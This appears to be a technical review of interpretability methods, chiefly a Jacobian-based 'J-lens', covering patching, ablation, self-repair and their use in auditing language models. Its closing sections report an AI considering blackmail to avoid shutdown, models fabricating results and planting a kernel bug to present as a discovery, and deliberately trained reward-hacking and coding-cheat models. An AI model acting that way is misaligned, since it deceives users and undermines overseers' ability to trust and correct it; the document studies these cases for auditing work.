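Both mismatches also occur within a single small model, in a study that didn't use a lens. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes on a grid, which it learned to do perfectly. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and keeps a vector for each one. An extra position, called CLS, collects information from the patches, and the model classifies the image from the final state of CLS.

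A patching experiment tested whether the model used the information in a square's hidden state. One image contained a square and a rectangle, and a second contained only an identical square. Copying the middle-layer hidden state at the square's position from the first image into the second changed the predicted count from one to two. Copying in the other direction changed it from two to one. The square's hidden state therefore contained information about the rest of the image, and the model used it.

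Linear probes had difficulty reading the total count from object positions in the middle layers. In the final layers, they read it with more than 90% accuracy, but patching the object positions no longer changed the prediction. Probes could read the count from the CLS token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the prediction only in the final layers.

Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still moving information from the objects to CLS in the middle layers. Patching CLS there has little effect because later layers continue to update it. By the final layers, CLS has already received the information, and the count at the object positions is no longer passed on. They call this account preliminary.

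Part of this result is unsurprising given the model's design. The standard classifier reads only CLS after the last layer, so changing an object position there can't affect the answer. Similarly, for a language model on the spider prompt, the final-layer state at "webs" can't affect the prediction made after "is", so a word in its readout can't help explain "8". The same word in an earlier layer could help explain it, because attention can still copy information from that position.

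The information that changes the answer may not be the total count, which could explain how a state can be causal but poorly decodable. A signal meaning "there is another object" would be enough to change the answer from one to two. When the original image had four objects, patching the rectangle together with any two of the three squares never restored the full count, which fits a partial signal. The probes may also have been weak, since each was trained on only 750 images, with one 768-dimensional state per image. The researchers checked 20 image pairs and found the same general pattern, but all the results came from one trained model.

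### Failed interventions and backup copies

A model may use a concept even if intervening on it doesn't change the output. The intervention may miss the concept, for instance because the J-lens vector captures only a small part of it. Or the model may have a second copy elsewhere, so changing one makes no difference.

The best defence against the first objection is a control task where the same intervention works. In the language experiment, the swap that left continuations in Spanish made Claude report the language as French, so Claude can use the "Spanish" vector. The line-length experiment has a weaker control, because the number vectors were active when Claude answered the questions but almost absent when it continued the text.

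In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues wrote 63 prompts that implied a concept without naming it, such as a description of a trip with croissants and the Louvre. Claude had to name the country or, in a second version, name any other country. Removing the "France" vector from the earlier intermediate layers had almost no effect on the first task, but in the second it made Claude name France about five times as often. Removing the vector for another concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect, so the errors came from changing something Claude uses and not just from disturbing the model.

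The second objection still applies to naming, because Claude could have worked out France again in later layers from the croissants and the Louvre. Removing the vector from later layers made Claude less likely to name France, so it does need the concept there. These results support the conclusion that naming doesn't depend on the earlier copy.

A backup copy is just as plausible in the language experiment. The researchers swapped the vectors only at the question's tokens, so attention could still retrieve the language from the unchanged hidden states of the passage. Extending the swap to every position in the passage would test this. If the continuation remained in Spanish, the next step would be to look for a different direction that changes the language of the continuation but not the reported language. Finding one would be much better evidence for two separate representations than a swap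 that fails to change the continuation.

Elazar and colleagues tested whether BERT restores deleted information. They deleted coarse part of speech from one layer and then trained new probes on the layers above. In the version where BERT could see the word, these probes were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than normal after a deletion from one of the first seven layers, and 17 to 46 points less accurate after a deletion from a higher layer. BERT had often recovered much of the property, so an unchanged output after an early deletion would have been poor evidence that it wasn't using part of speech. Such recovery is one form of self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a deletion. It is less of a concern for the phrase-boundary result, because the researchers deleted the boundaries after the last layer, leaving no later layer to restore them.

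A researcher can also prevent recovery by clamping, or holding selected coordinates at a fixed value in every later layer and at every position. Gurnee and colleagues used clamping in a task where Claude had to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. They split each concept's representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part put the new item among Claude's top five answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part. When they swapped the outside part while clamping the relevant J-lens coordinates to their original values, the rate fell from 5% to zero. The outside part had therefore affected the answer only because later layers copied the concept back into the J-space.

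If an edit leaves the output unchanged, a researcher would instead hold the coordinates at the new value so that later layers couldn't restore the old one. This works only for copies of the information that the researcher knows how to find. Elazar and colleagues point out that their procedure removes only information that a linear probe can read, and in some cases probes on later layers became more accurate after a deletion. A copy that linear probes can't read would undermine every control described here, except deletion at a point where no later layers remain to decode it.

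## Interventions that test a readout, and how they can mislead

A coordinate swap can produce evidence against a readout. If Claude reaches "8" through "spider", then swapping the coordinates for "spider" and "ant" should produce "6", and any other answer counts against that explanation. But "6" can also appear for reasons unrelated to looking up how many legs an ant has, and most of the work in these experiments is ruling out those reasons.

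### From "spider" to "6"

As a formula, the coordinate swap that Gurnee and colleagues use involves a matrix $V$, whose two columns are the J-lens vectors $v_s$ for "spider" and $v_a$ for "ant":

$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c).$$

The pseudoinverse $V^{\dagger}$ gives the coefficients $c$ of the combination of the two vectors that is closest to $h$, and $\sigma$ swaps those coefficients. Suppose that $v_s = (1, 0, 0)$ for "spider", $v_a = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ for "ant", and $h = (1, 0, 5)$. The pseudoinverse gives $c = (1, 0)$, which is one unit of "spider" and no "ant", even though the inner product of $h$ with $v_a$ is 0.6. The swap changes the hidden state to $(0.6, 0.8, 5)$, replacing "spider" with "ant" at the same strength and leaving the third coordinate unchanged.

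The spider prompt is one of several worked examples. Gurnee and colleagues also ran a systematic test on 50 factual prompts that each required an unstated intermediate. They replaced the intermediate with a random one from the same category, and counted a success only if the answer that fits the replacement became the model's most likely output. This happened in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

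An edit that merely disrupted the model would rarely produce the answer the researchers had predicted. This is less true for leg counts, where only a few numbers are plausible, than for questions with hundreds of possible answers. The failures are as hard to interpret as those with the number words.

### Checking for a smuggled answer

The "spider" vector might itself contain some "8", and the "ant" vector some "6". Suppose that

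$$v_s = s + 0.3\,e_8, \qquad v_a = a + 0.3\,e_6,$$

where $s$ and $a$ are the pure animal concepts and $e_8$ and $e_6$ are the directions for the two answers. Exchanging $v_s$ for $v_a$ then replaces 0.3 units of "8" with 0.3 units of "6". That could be enough to change the output even if no later layer uses $s$ or $a$ at all.

To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly, and applied both kinds of swap over different ranges of layers. In the toy example, swapping "8" for "6" exchanges the same 0.3 units as swapping the animals. If only those units mattered, both swaps would start to work at the same depth. In the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate took effect a median of "approximately 17 percent earlier" than swapping the answer. The researchers number the layers from 0 to 100, so this presumably means 17% of the model's depth, or about ten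 layers in a model with 60. They conclude that the model represents the intermediate and uses it before computing the answer.

The control does not rule out the possibility that the "ant" vector contains some "6" while the "spider" vector contains no "8". In that case, swapping the answers in the early layers would exchange almost nothing, but swapping the intermediate concepts would still add a little "6". Adding a fixed amount of "6" in the early layers would test for this. Such an imbalance is unlikely to explain the whole result, though, because the researchers chose the replacements at random, and there is no reason for the replacements to contain their answers more often than the original concepts do.

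Multi-step arithmetic gives some independent support for J-lens readouts. On (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens listed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers, and patching experiments showed that the model depended on each value at the same depths. Nanda points out that the layer ranges also match when the researchers estimate each number's vector from average differences between hidden states, without the J-lens. He thinks this rules out a fair number of ways the result could be spurious.

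### Probes built without the lens

Even a well-timed swap along J-lens vectors doesn't show that the J-space has a special role, because the same concept might also exist outside it in a form that would change the answer just as well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a second representation of each intermediate on 90 two-step prompts. For China, for example, they averaged the hidden states from prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all intermediates. Because the questions have different answers, the averaging also dilutes any single answer, such as "Beijing".

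They then split each of these probes into a combination of 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for 10% to 15% of the probe's variance. Swapping China for another country along that part alone produced the new country's answer in 61% of trials, about the same as swapping the plain J-lens vectors (60%). Swapping along the remainder, which is most of the probe, succeeded in 28% of trials.

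To test whether the remainder worked through the J-space, the researchers clamped the original intermediate's J-space coordinates at their normal values. The remainder's success rate fell to 6%.

Under this clamp, the J-space part of the hidden state still indicates China while the remainder indicates, for example, France. The 6% success rate could therefore mean that the remainder normally contributes something but is overridden when the two conflict. Swapping only the J-space part creates the opposite conflict, since the remainder initially still indicates China, and this swap succeeds 61% of the time. The J-space part is clearly more influential, but the 6% figure does not measure how much the remainder contributes in an ordinary run.

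### The Qwen replication and linear shortcuts

Nanda and his colleagues repeated the two-step test on Qwen 3.6 27B and measured how much each swap raised the probability of the new correct answer. Swapping the intermediate raised it slightly, which at first looked like a modest replication. But they also swapped the answers as a baseline, and found this to "strictly dominate" swapping the intermediates. Early intermediate swaps had an advantage in Claude, but not in Qwen.

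Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy, and included pairs such as France and Paris whose vectors are linearly related. Consider the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", and suppose that

$$w_{\text{Paris}} = w_{\text{France}} + k, \qquad w_{\text{Beijing}} = w_{\text{China}} + k,$$

where $k$ means "is a capital city" and is perpendicular to both countries. "Champagne" could contribute $w_{\text{France}}$ while "capital city" contributes $k$, in parallel. Their sum is already $w_{\text{Paris}}$, with no lookup needed.

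Exchanging France for China turns $w_{\text{France}} + k$ into $w_{\text{China}} + k$, which is $w_{\text{Beijing}}$, as the two-step account predicts. We can conclude that the model uses the France component, because changing it changes the answer, but it would be a mistake to conclude that one stage identifies the country and a later stage takes that country as its input.

Swapping Paris for Beijing gives exactly the same final state as swapping the countries, so under the shortcut the two swaps should be about equally effective at any depth. Nanda saw comparable effects on some of the Qwen prompts he inspected. On Claude, swapping the intermediate was significantly more effective than swapping the answer in the layers where he would expect the model to have the intermediate but not yet the answer, so he considers the shortcut unlikely in Claude. The same comparison counts against a simpler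 version, in which France and Paris are similar enough that changing one approximates changing the other.

His explanation of the Qwen result is plausible but untested. An imprecise vector for France could also weaken the intermediate swap, and an answer swap always works if it comes late enough, because it replaces the word that the model is about to output. Harder questions would help, and so would questions where several intermediates share an answer, such as how many legs an animal has. If adding the same vector to "ant" and to "bee" gave exactly "6" both times, "ant" and "bee" would have to be the same vector. Leg counts are therefore less vulnerable to this shortcut than capitals, which differ for every country. But "ant" and "bee" might both overlap somewhat with "6", so the depth comparison is still necessary.

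### Making the model say the word

Adding a J-lens vector can change behaviour merely by making the model output the corresponding word, and the rest of the response then follows from that word. For instance, if the intervention makes a model write "this insect", the model may then give six as the number of legs only because its own text mentions an insect. For this reason, Nanda is less confident in interventions on long sampled responses, including those that remove words about being tested.

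One remedy is to look for an effect on a different word before the injected word can appear in the text. The change from "8" to "6" meets this condition because Claude never outputs "ant". The language swaps that turned "Peseta" into "Franc" also meet it.

Gurnee and colleagues give a cleaner example. The prompt listed past choices between A and B, the last of which was A, and told Claude that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad. Claude had to decide whether to repeat its choice or switch, and answer with a single letter. The J-lens listed words such as "repeat" on the happy version and "switch" on the sad version. Swapping these contents between the two prompts reversed the answer in both directions. Neither word is particularly connected to A or B outside this prompt, so making the model more likely to say "switch" would not by itself produce "B".

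The evidence from poetry is slightly less clear. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. Nanda takes this as evidence that the model chooses earlier words to suit a later one. But "morning light" is a common phrase, so a simple association between the two words could account for some of the effect.

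Another check is whether the model says the injected word where it has no reason to. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its hidden states and asked what it detected. They added the "lightning" vector throughout the user's message. Claude reported lightning when it had to name the thought but did not say the word earlier in its response, so the vector did not push it to say "lightning" regardless of context.

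### How well lens interventions control a model

Some evaluations deliberately count an intervention as successful when the model outputs the chosen word. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tried to make four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama3-8b, mention ten topics such as coffee, chess and yoga. They used 210 open-ended prompts on which any of the topics could plausibly come up. For both the logit lens and the tuned lens, they calculated the lens's token scores, raised the score of the chosen word to a multiple of the highest score, and converted the scores back into a hidden state with a pseudoinverse.

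One study compared interventions using the logit lens and the tuned lens with interventions using probes, steering vectors computed from pairs of contrasting sentences, and sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of features that researchers then label. The lenses generally performed best across ten topics. When the text stayed close to its normal coherence, the chosen word appeared about 50% of the time with the logit lens and 60% with the tuned lens. A language model rated coherence, and its ratings agreed well with human ones.

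Stronger edits raised the success rate until it levelled off, but they also made the text less coherent. At high strength, one continuation about a favourite song consisted almost entirely of the word "Yoga". On the three models that could follow instructions, asking the model to talk about the topic gave a better combination of success and coherence than any internal intervention.

These figures measure how well an edit can control the output under conditions the researchers chose to be easy, not how often a word in an ordinary readout contributes to the computation. The model didn't have to represent yoga before the edit, so making it write about yoga is weak evidence of what it was doing beforehand.

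The edits from sparse autoencoders were nearly perpendicular to those from the lenses, even when both introduced the same topic. At least two different directions can therefore make a model write about yoga, so success with one doesn't show that it is the direction the model itself uses. The probes classified every test sentence correctly on all ten topics, but they needed much larger edits than the lenses to get reasonable results. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the probes had learned features that merely accompanied the topics in the training sentences.

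### Removing a falsehood from Minerva-7B

Removing a word can mislead in the same way as adding one. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* tested whether Minerva-7B retains a fact when its answer goes along with a falsehood. The researchers paired each of 25 facts with five ways of introducing a false version, such as presupposing it in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" Minerva answered 29 of the 125 prompts wrongly. In 25 of those, the J-lens still ranked the true name among its top ten tokens in at least one layer from 19 to 29 of the model's 32.

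The researchers then removed the J-lens direction for the false name at every position in those layers and reran Minerva. Two people labelled the new answers without knowing which intervention had produced them. After settling their disagreements, they counted 11 answers as corrected, 5 as partly corrected, 6 as unchanged and 3 as worse.

| Direction removed | Answers corrected, out of 25 | Answers changed in any way |
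|---|---|---|
| False name | 11 | 22 |
| Random direction | 0 | 7 |
| Unrelated token | 0 | 3 |
| True name | 0 | 12 |

Removing a random direction is a weak control, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions a random direction accounts for very little of any given state. The control with the true name, which is much better, changed 12 answers and corrected none, so changing the output does not by itself produce correct answers.

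It is less clear that the corrections depended on the true name the lens had found. When the researchers removed the true name's direction on 116 prompts that Minerva had answered correctly, the name disappeared from 99 answers. In one, Minerva attributed the Mona Lisa to "an Italian artist named Italian painter". The researchers present this as a check that the procedure removes what it should. It is a good check, but it also shows that the intervention works much like banning a word. With "London" unavailable, "Paris" may be the next most likely word whether or not an intermediate layer had singled it out.

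A useful comparison would be to block the false name only at the output, leaving the hidden states unchanged. If this corrected about as many answers, the experiment would not be evidence about the intermediate layers. Comparing these results with errors where the J-lens did not find the truth would also help, but there were only four such errors.

The sample is also small. With 11 successes in 25 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 27% to 63%. Eighteen of the prompts used the presupposed version of a falsehood, so the researchers limit their causal claim to presupposed falsehoods.

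A probe trained to distinguish true premises from false ones reached 77% accuracy at layer 10, but removing its direction restored none of the 25 answers and changed only three. The researchers take this as proof of a broader claim, that decodable information need not control the output. The claim is right, but this result is weak evidence for it. They removed the direction in layers 19 to 29, where the probe's accuracy was only about 61%, and did not test removal at layer 10. The probe also measures whether a premise is false, which is different from the name "London", so there is no strong reason to expect that removing its direction would make the model say "Paris".

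### Errors that steering magnifies

An intervention can also test the right concept with a poor vector. Let $u$ be the direction that the model really uses and $e$ a perpendicular error, both of length 1, and suppose that the lens supplies

$$v = 0.6\,u + 0.8\,e.$$

If the hidden state contains one unit of $u$, ablating $v$ gives

$$u - 0.6\,v = 0.64\,u - 0.48\,e.$$

Almost two-thirds of the concept remains, so a small effect on the answer would not show that the concept is unimportant. Removing all of it by steering requires subtracting $v/0.6$, or about $1.67\,v$. That also subtracts 1.33 units of $e$, more than the original amount of the concept, so any change in behaviour could be due to the error. For this reason, Nanda expects errors in J-lens vectors to matter more for interventions than for reading.

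A second vector for the same concept, obtained by another method, is a useful check because it is unlikely to contain the same error. The probes for unstated intermediates partly served this purpose in Claude. A random vector of the same length would show how much disturbance the model tolerates, but it would not reveal an error in the original vector that points towards something meaningful.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared vectors from different lenses. On two-step prompts, ablating the J-lens vector for the intermediate result changed Claude's output distribution about twice as much as ablating the logit-lens or tuned-lens vector. The larger change could simply mean that ablating the J-lens vector did more damage. The swap results are more convincing because a swap succeeds only if the model gives a specific answer. J-lens swaps succeeded substantially more often than logit-lens or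 tuned-lens swaps on all three Claude models.

The choice of lens made almost no difference on Minerva. An automatic check found the true name in 13 of the 25 answers after removal of the J-lens direction, and in 12 after removal of the logit-lens direction. The check is more lenient than the human annotators because it accepts some wrong answers that contain the right name. The small difference is consistent with the layers used, since the Minerva intervention covered 61% to 94% of the model's depth, and in Claude the two lenses' readouts converge at roughly those depths. A better vector matters more in earlier layers.

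### States the model never produces

Even a perfect swap creates an unusual hidden state. On the spider prompt, "ant" replaces "spider", but the rest of the state may still encode silk, webs and eight-legged bodies. Very few of the model's training texts would probably produce that combination. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that their edited states may lie outside the model's normal range. They argue that the edits are still reasonable because layers add their updates to the residual stream and concepts tend to correspond to directions in it.

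That argument works better for small edits than for large ones. Suppose a later neuron outputs $\max(0, x - 3)$, and $x$ never exceeds 2 on real text. An edit that raises $x$ to 5 makes the neuron output 2. The edit has a real causal effect, but through a neuron that plays no part in the model's ordinary behaviour.

Patching can reduce this risk if the replacement comes from a real run, for example on a prompt that describes an ant and asks how many legs it has. It helps most when the researcher copies the whole state, because copying one direction still combines parts of two different runs. Gradually raising the strength of an edit also helps, because an effect that appears only at extreme strengths is more likely to come from damage.

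A large intervention by Gurnee and colleagues shows how to check for general damage. At each position in a band of layers, they removed the ten strongest J-lens directions. They spared directions for tokens among the model's ten most likely outputs, to avoid just deleting the answer. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Most next-word predictions on ordinary text changed much less, and the model did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage.

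The ablation did not simply stop the model from working, but the pattern across tasks is not entirely clean. Translation, summarisation and sonnet writing also suffered badly. These tasks need long outputs, where small errors can accumulate, while many of the unaffected tasks need only a label or a short answer. Mathematics problems do not fit this explanation. Claude was much more robust to the ablation when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer the same problems directly, even though writing out the working takes more text. We would expect this if the ablation mainly removed intermediate values that the model can also write in its output.

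### Dormant pathways and the subspace illusion

Even without an extreme edit, a swap can produce the predicted answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) called this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, a study of patching along selected directions.

A model with three hidden coordinates is enough to produce it. On a spider prompt the hidden state is (1, 0, 1), and on an ant prompt it is (−1, 0, −1). The output is

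$$y = 2h_2 + h_3,$$

and the model answers "8" if $y$ is positive and "6" if it is negative. The first coordinate records the animal, but nothing reads it. The third records the animal too, and the model uses it. The second would affect the output if it ever changed, but it is zero on both prompts.

Patching the direction (1, 1, 0) from the ant run into the spider run changes the state to (0, −1, 1), so $y = -1$ and the model answers "6", as it does on the ant prompt. The patch appears to succeed even though the third coordinate, which the model actually uses, still indicates a spider. The answer changes because the patch uses information from the first coordinate, which has no effect on the output, to activate the second, which is normally dormant.

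One check is to split the direction into the part later layers can read and the part they can't, then patch only the readable part. Here the readable part is (0, 1, 0). Both runs have a zero component along it, so patching it changes nothing and the apparent effect disappears. Patching the direction the model uses, (0, 0, 1), gives (1, 0, −1) and still produces "6".

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly. They argued that the definition also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, so a test based on it can reject good explanations. They attributed the illusions found in real models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions.

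A direction can include an unread component without being faulty. In the toy model, patching along (1, 0, 1) replaces the spider state with exactly the ant state, even though the direction includes the unread first coordinate. Makelov and colleagues also gave an example where patching along a direction worked, and they did not claim that it always misleads. The dispute is mainly about how to tell misleading patches from sound ones. Even when a patch succeeds, researchers still need evidence that the direction carries the information in ordinary runs and that later layers use it there.

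The J-lens removes one ingredient of the illusion, because its vectors have no component along directions that later layers never pass on. A token's J-lens vector is $J_\ell^\top w_t$, so if a direction $d$ has no average effect on the final state ($J_\ell d = 0$), the vector's inner product with $d$ is zero. The vectors can still contain the other ingredient, dormant directions, because a Jacobian measures what would happen if the activation changed along a direction, not whether it does change.

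In the toy model, the gradient of $y$ is (0, 2, 1), which corresponds to a J-lens vector. Ablating it on the spider prompt changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (1, −0.4, 0.8) and reduces $y$ from 1 to 0. The dormant second coordinate accounts for 0.8 of that reduction, and the third, which the model uses, accounts for only 0.2. The example is extreme because the dormant coordinate has twice the weight of the active one, but it shows that ablating a causally derived vector can still change the output through a pathway the model doesn't use. Comparing natural runs on many spider and ant prompts would show that the second coordinate never varies.

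### Self-repair that hides an effect

Later layers can also compensate for an intervention, as BERT's did when they recovered deleted information about parts of speech. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed the output of single attention layers from a language model as it recalled facts, and found that another attention layer often compensated for part of the removed layer's effect. They called this the Hydra effect.

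Suppose an attention layer adds 3 to the logit for "8". When a researcher removes that layer, a later one adds 2 more than before. The logit falls by only 1, so the researcher underestimates the removed layer's normal contribution by two-thirds. McGrath and colleagues also found late multilayer perceptrons that lower the logit of the model's leading token. If such a layer lowers the logit less when an earlier layer's removal has already reduced it, the result looks like repair even though no backup copy of the removed computation exists.

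Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that a model's compensation for a removed component is incomplete and varies a lot between prompts. The final normalisation causes some of this compensation. Removing a component can shorten the residual vector, so normalisation scales up everything that remains, including other evidence for the same answer.

A researcher can separate a component's original contribution from the later layers' repair by holding those layers' outputs at their values from the unedited run and measuring what the edit changes. The difference between this effect and the effect when the later layers run freely shows how much they compensated. Both measurements are needed, because freezing the later layers can make a component appear to contribute to an answer even if a later layer would always have cancelled its output.

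Gurnee and colleagues clamped the exchanged coordinates in their swaps on Claude. The clamp doesn't affect a copy of the intermediate in another direction, and the words "spins webs" are still in the prompt. When a swap fails, Claude may therefore have used the intermediate and recovered it from that copy or from the prompt.

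## Readouts in audits and monitoring

An auditor looking for deception or other hidden problems in a model usually doesn't know which concept to look for or intervene on, and a readout can suggest one. If the J-lens lists "secret" while a model is using a tool, the auditor has a reason to reread that part of the transcript, run similar prompts where there is nothing to hide, and remove the "secret" direction to see what changes. The list can't confirm a suspicion that the auditor formed from it. Confirmation has to come from the similar prompts and the intervention, because their results could contradict the suspicion.

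Nanda expects the J-lens to be good mainly for finding considerations that an auditor may have missed, and would like to use it on Google's Gemini models. He doesn't expect it to flag everything important and wouldn't be surprised if it were no help in any given investigation, though he says almost no interpretability technique does better. He trusts it less for interventions. Gurnee and colleagues call it a useful addition to auditing but do not claim it is sufficient. A well-practised bad behaviour might bypass the J-space, and the key concept in a plan may have no single-token name.

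### How many suspicious words to expect

A suspicious word in a readout needs following up because it can appear by chance. Suppose an auditor reads the top 10 words at each of 500 token positions and 20 layers, which gives 100,000 entries. If one entry in 10,000 (a made-up rate) is a word like "fake" or "secret" by chance, the auditor should expect 10 such words even from a model with no hidden behaviour. These words will probably cluster, because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states and a stray word tends to recur over several of them, which looks like corroboration. An auditor who decides beforehand to read only one position, such as the start of the response, sees 200 entries and should expect 0.02 suspicious words by chance.

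For the second calculation, suppose that 1% of transcripts involve real deception, and that the lens flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 transcripts, it flags 80 of the 100 deceptive ones and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. The probability that a flagged transcript is deceptive is then

$$\frac{80}{80 + 495} \approx 14\%.$$

A flag raises the probability well above 1%, which is a good reason to read the transcript, but six flags in seven are false alarms. A flag from a second test with the same error rates would raise the probability to 72% if the two tests' errors were independent. A behavioural test on new prompts comes much closer to being independent than a check for another word in the same hidden state.

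### The blackmail evaluation

In one of Anthropic's evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant at a company. It reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to the positions before Sonnet's response. The lens listed "leverage" and "scandal" at the emails about the affair, then "threat", "survival" and "shutdown" at the announcement. At the last position before the response, it listed "leverage", "threatening", "assassination", "murder" and "solution". Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as Sonnet noticing an opportunity for blackmail and considering coercion.

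The words don't establish that Sonnet was considering blackmail. The emails contain a secret, a threat and a motive, and someone summarising the plot might use most of the same words without considering blackmail. Sonnet never attempted blackmail in 180 ordinary runs. The intervention that followed also tested a different set of words.

Early in the prompt, the J-lens had listed "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that Sonnet recognised the situation as artificial. The researchers collected 28 such tokens, including "scenario", "simulation", "mock" and "testing", from the top 20 entries at various layers and positions in six versions of the prompt. They removed the J-lens directions for all 28 at every position in the intermediate layers and ran each version 30 times.

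| | Without ablation | With ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's written reasoning calls the scenario a test | 71% | 3% |
| Sonnet attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

If the ablation had made no difference, the chance of all 13 attempts occurring in ablated runs would be about 1 in 10,000. This treats the runs as independent, although they come from only six prompts. So the readout led to a hypothesis about behaviour, and the ablation did change that behaviour. In most of the ablated runs, Sonnet still declined on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour doesn't depend only on recognising a test.

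It is much less clear how the ablation worked. Removing a word's direction from the later layers also makes a model less likely to write that word, as happened with "France" in the naming experiment. Suppressing words about testing would therefore cause at least part of the drop from 71% to 3%, even if Sonnet still recognised the test. It might also cause the blackmail. Sonnet writes out its reasoning before it acts, and without the ablation it typically began by calling the situation "clearly a test of my ethics". If it can't easily write this, it has to write something else and may reach a different decision.

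Researchers could separate these explanations by removing the directions only from the earlier intermediate layers, where removing "France" left naming almost intact, or by blocking the 28 words at the output without changing the hidden states. If blocking the words produced as much blackmail as removing the directions, the original experiment would be no evidence of silent recognition. Removing 28 unrelated directions would show how often Sonnet attempts blackmail when its hidden states are merely disturbed.

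### Fabricated search results and other transcripts

In an audit of Claude Opus 4.5, an auditing agent told the model to search for whatever it was curious about, and Opus looked up recent interpretability research. The auditor returned made-up results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. Opus ignored these results and reported progress in interpretability that it had invented. At a position inside the made-up results, the J-lens listed "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison". Gurnee and colleagues conclude that Opus left the results out because it had recognised a prompt injection.

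The readout is fairly convincing evidence that Opus recognised the injection, because a story about a disbanded research team wouldn't normally bring up words as specific as "injection" and "poison". But no intervention tested whether Opus left the results out for that reason. It could have recognised the injection but omitted the results because they made its developer look bad. One test would be to remove the "fake" and "injection" directions and see whether Opus then reports the results. Another would be to give it made-up results that praise Anthropic, which it should also omit if recognition is the reason. Recognition also doesn't explain why Opus invented progress instead of saying that it distrusted the results.

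The researchers also read transcripts from the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release, again without interventions. In one, Opus failed to find a bug in an operating system's kernel, so it planned to insert one and present it as a discovery. The J-lens listed "panic" at the comma where the plan changed, and "fake" at the word "add", before Opus had written anything about deception. "Fake" fits what Opus was about to do. "Panic" is the standard term for a kernel crash, so it may only describe the kind of bug Opus had in mind, rather than an emotional reaction.

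In another transcript, a calculator tool returned a wrong answer, and Opus replaced it with the right one without telling the user. "Hiding" appeared in the readout as Opus called the tool, before the wrong answer had come back, so there was nothing to hide yet. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. An auditor who saw only the readout could easily have taken the word as evidence of a plan to conceal something.

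Even the meaning of "fake" depends on context. It seems to refer to the scenario in the blackmail evaluation, to the auditor's text in the search results, and to Opus's own fabrication in the kernel transcript. "Fictional" is just as ambiguous. It often ranked high when Sonnet was about to answer as a character assigned by the system prompt, so a monitor that treated the word as a sign that the model had recognised a test would raise false alarms on ordinary role play.

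### Models with a flaw built in

Researchers sometimes train a model to have a known flaw so they can test auditing methods on it. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) taught one that reward models, which score responses during training, have exploitable biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. The model learned to satisfy these biases and hide that it was doing so.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to this model at the start of its responses. They used unrelated prompts ("What is 17 times 23?"), prompts that touched on a bias (a request for a banana bread recipe) and questions about the model itself. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words for all three kinds of prompt. Neither word appeared when they applied the J-lens to a comparison model without the hidden objective, or when they applied the logit lens to the flawed model.

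The comparison model is a strong control because it shows that the two words aren't simply common at the start of a response. But the words could still reflect the subject of the training rather than an objective. The model had learned a great deal about biased reward models, and the topic might come up whether or not the model acts on what it learned. The multiplication question offers no obvious bias to exploit, so the words do little to explain the answer.

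No intervention followed here either, although this model is unusually well suited to one. Removing "reward" and "bias" might make the model less likely to write those words, but that shouldn't stop it from writing "chocolate". If the chocolate also disappeared from the banana bread, the usual objection would have little force.

The researchers also knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have had to pick them out from "ai", "chat", "assistant" and similar entries. Comparing the lists from two versions of the model would make the difference stand out, but the auditor would need a version without the flaw.

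The second model, from MacDiarmid and colleagues, had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Its developers fine-tuned it on synthetic documents that described ways of cheating, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and finally gave it safety training. Gurnee and colleagues counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" in its readouts on 40 ordinary coding prompts, with each response forced to start with "I". A comparison model's readouts contained almost none of these words. The second model's readouts already contained many after fine-tuning on the documents, before it had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. The count rose with reinforcement learning and fell somewhat with safety training.

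Gurnee and colleagues describe these words as a sign of deceptive intent. The rise and fall fit that interpretation, but the early appearance fits a simpler one, that the model had just been trained on a lot of text about cheating. Fine-tuning another model on documents that describe and condemn the same tricks would help distinguish the two interpretations. Their more modest conclusion, that the J-lens could serve as a screening tool, doesn't depend on which is right, because screening only requires the words to be more common in models that deserve a closer look.

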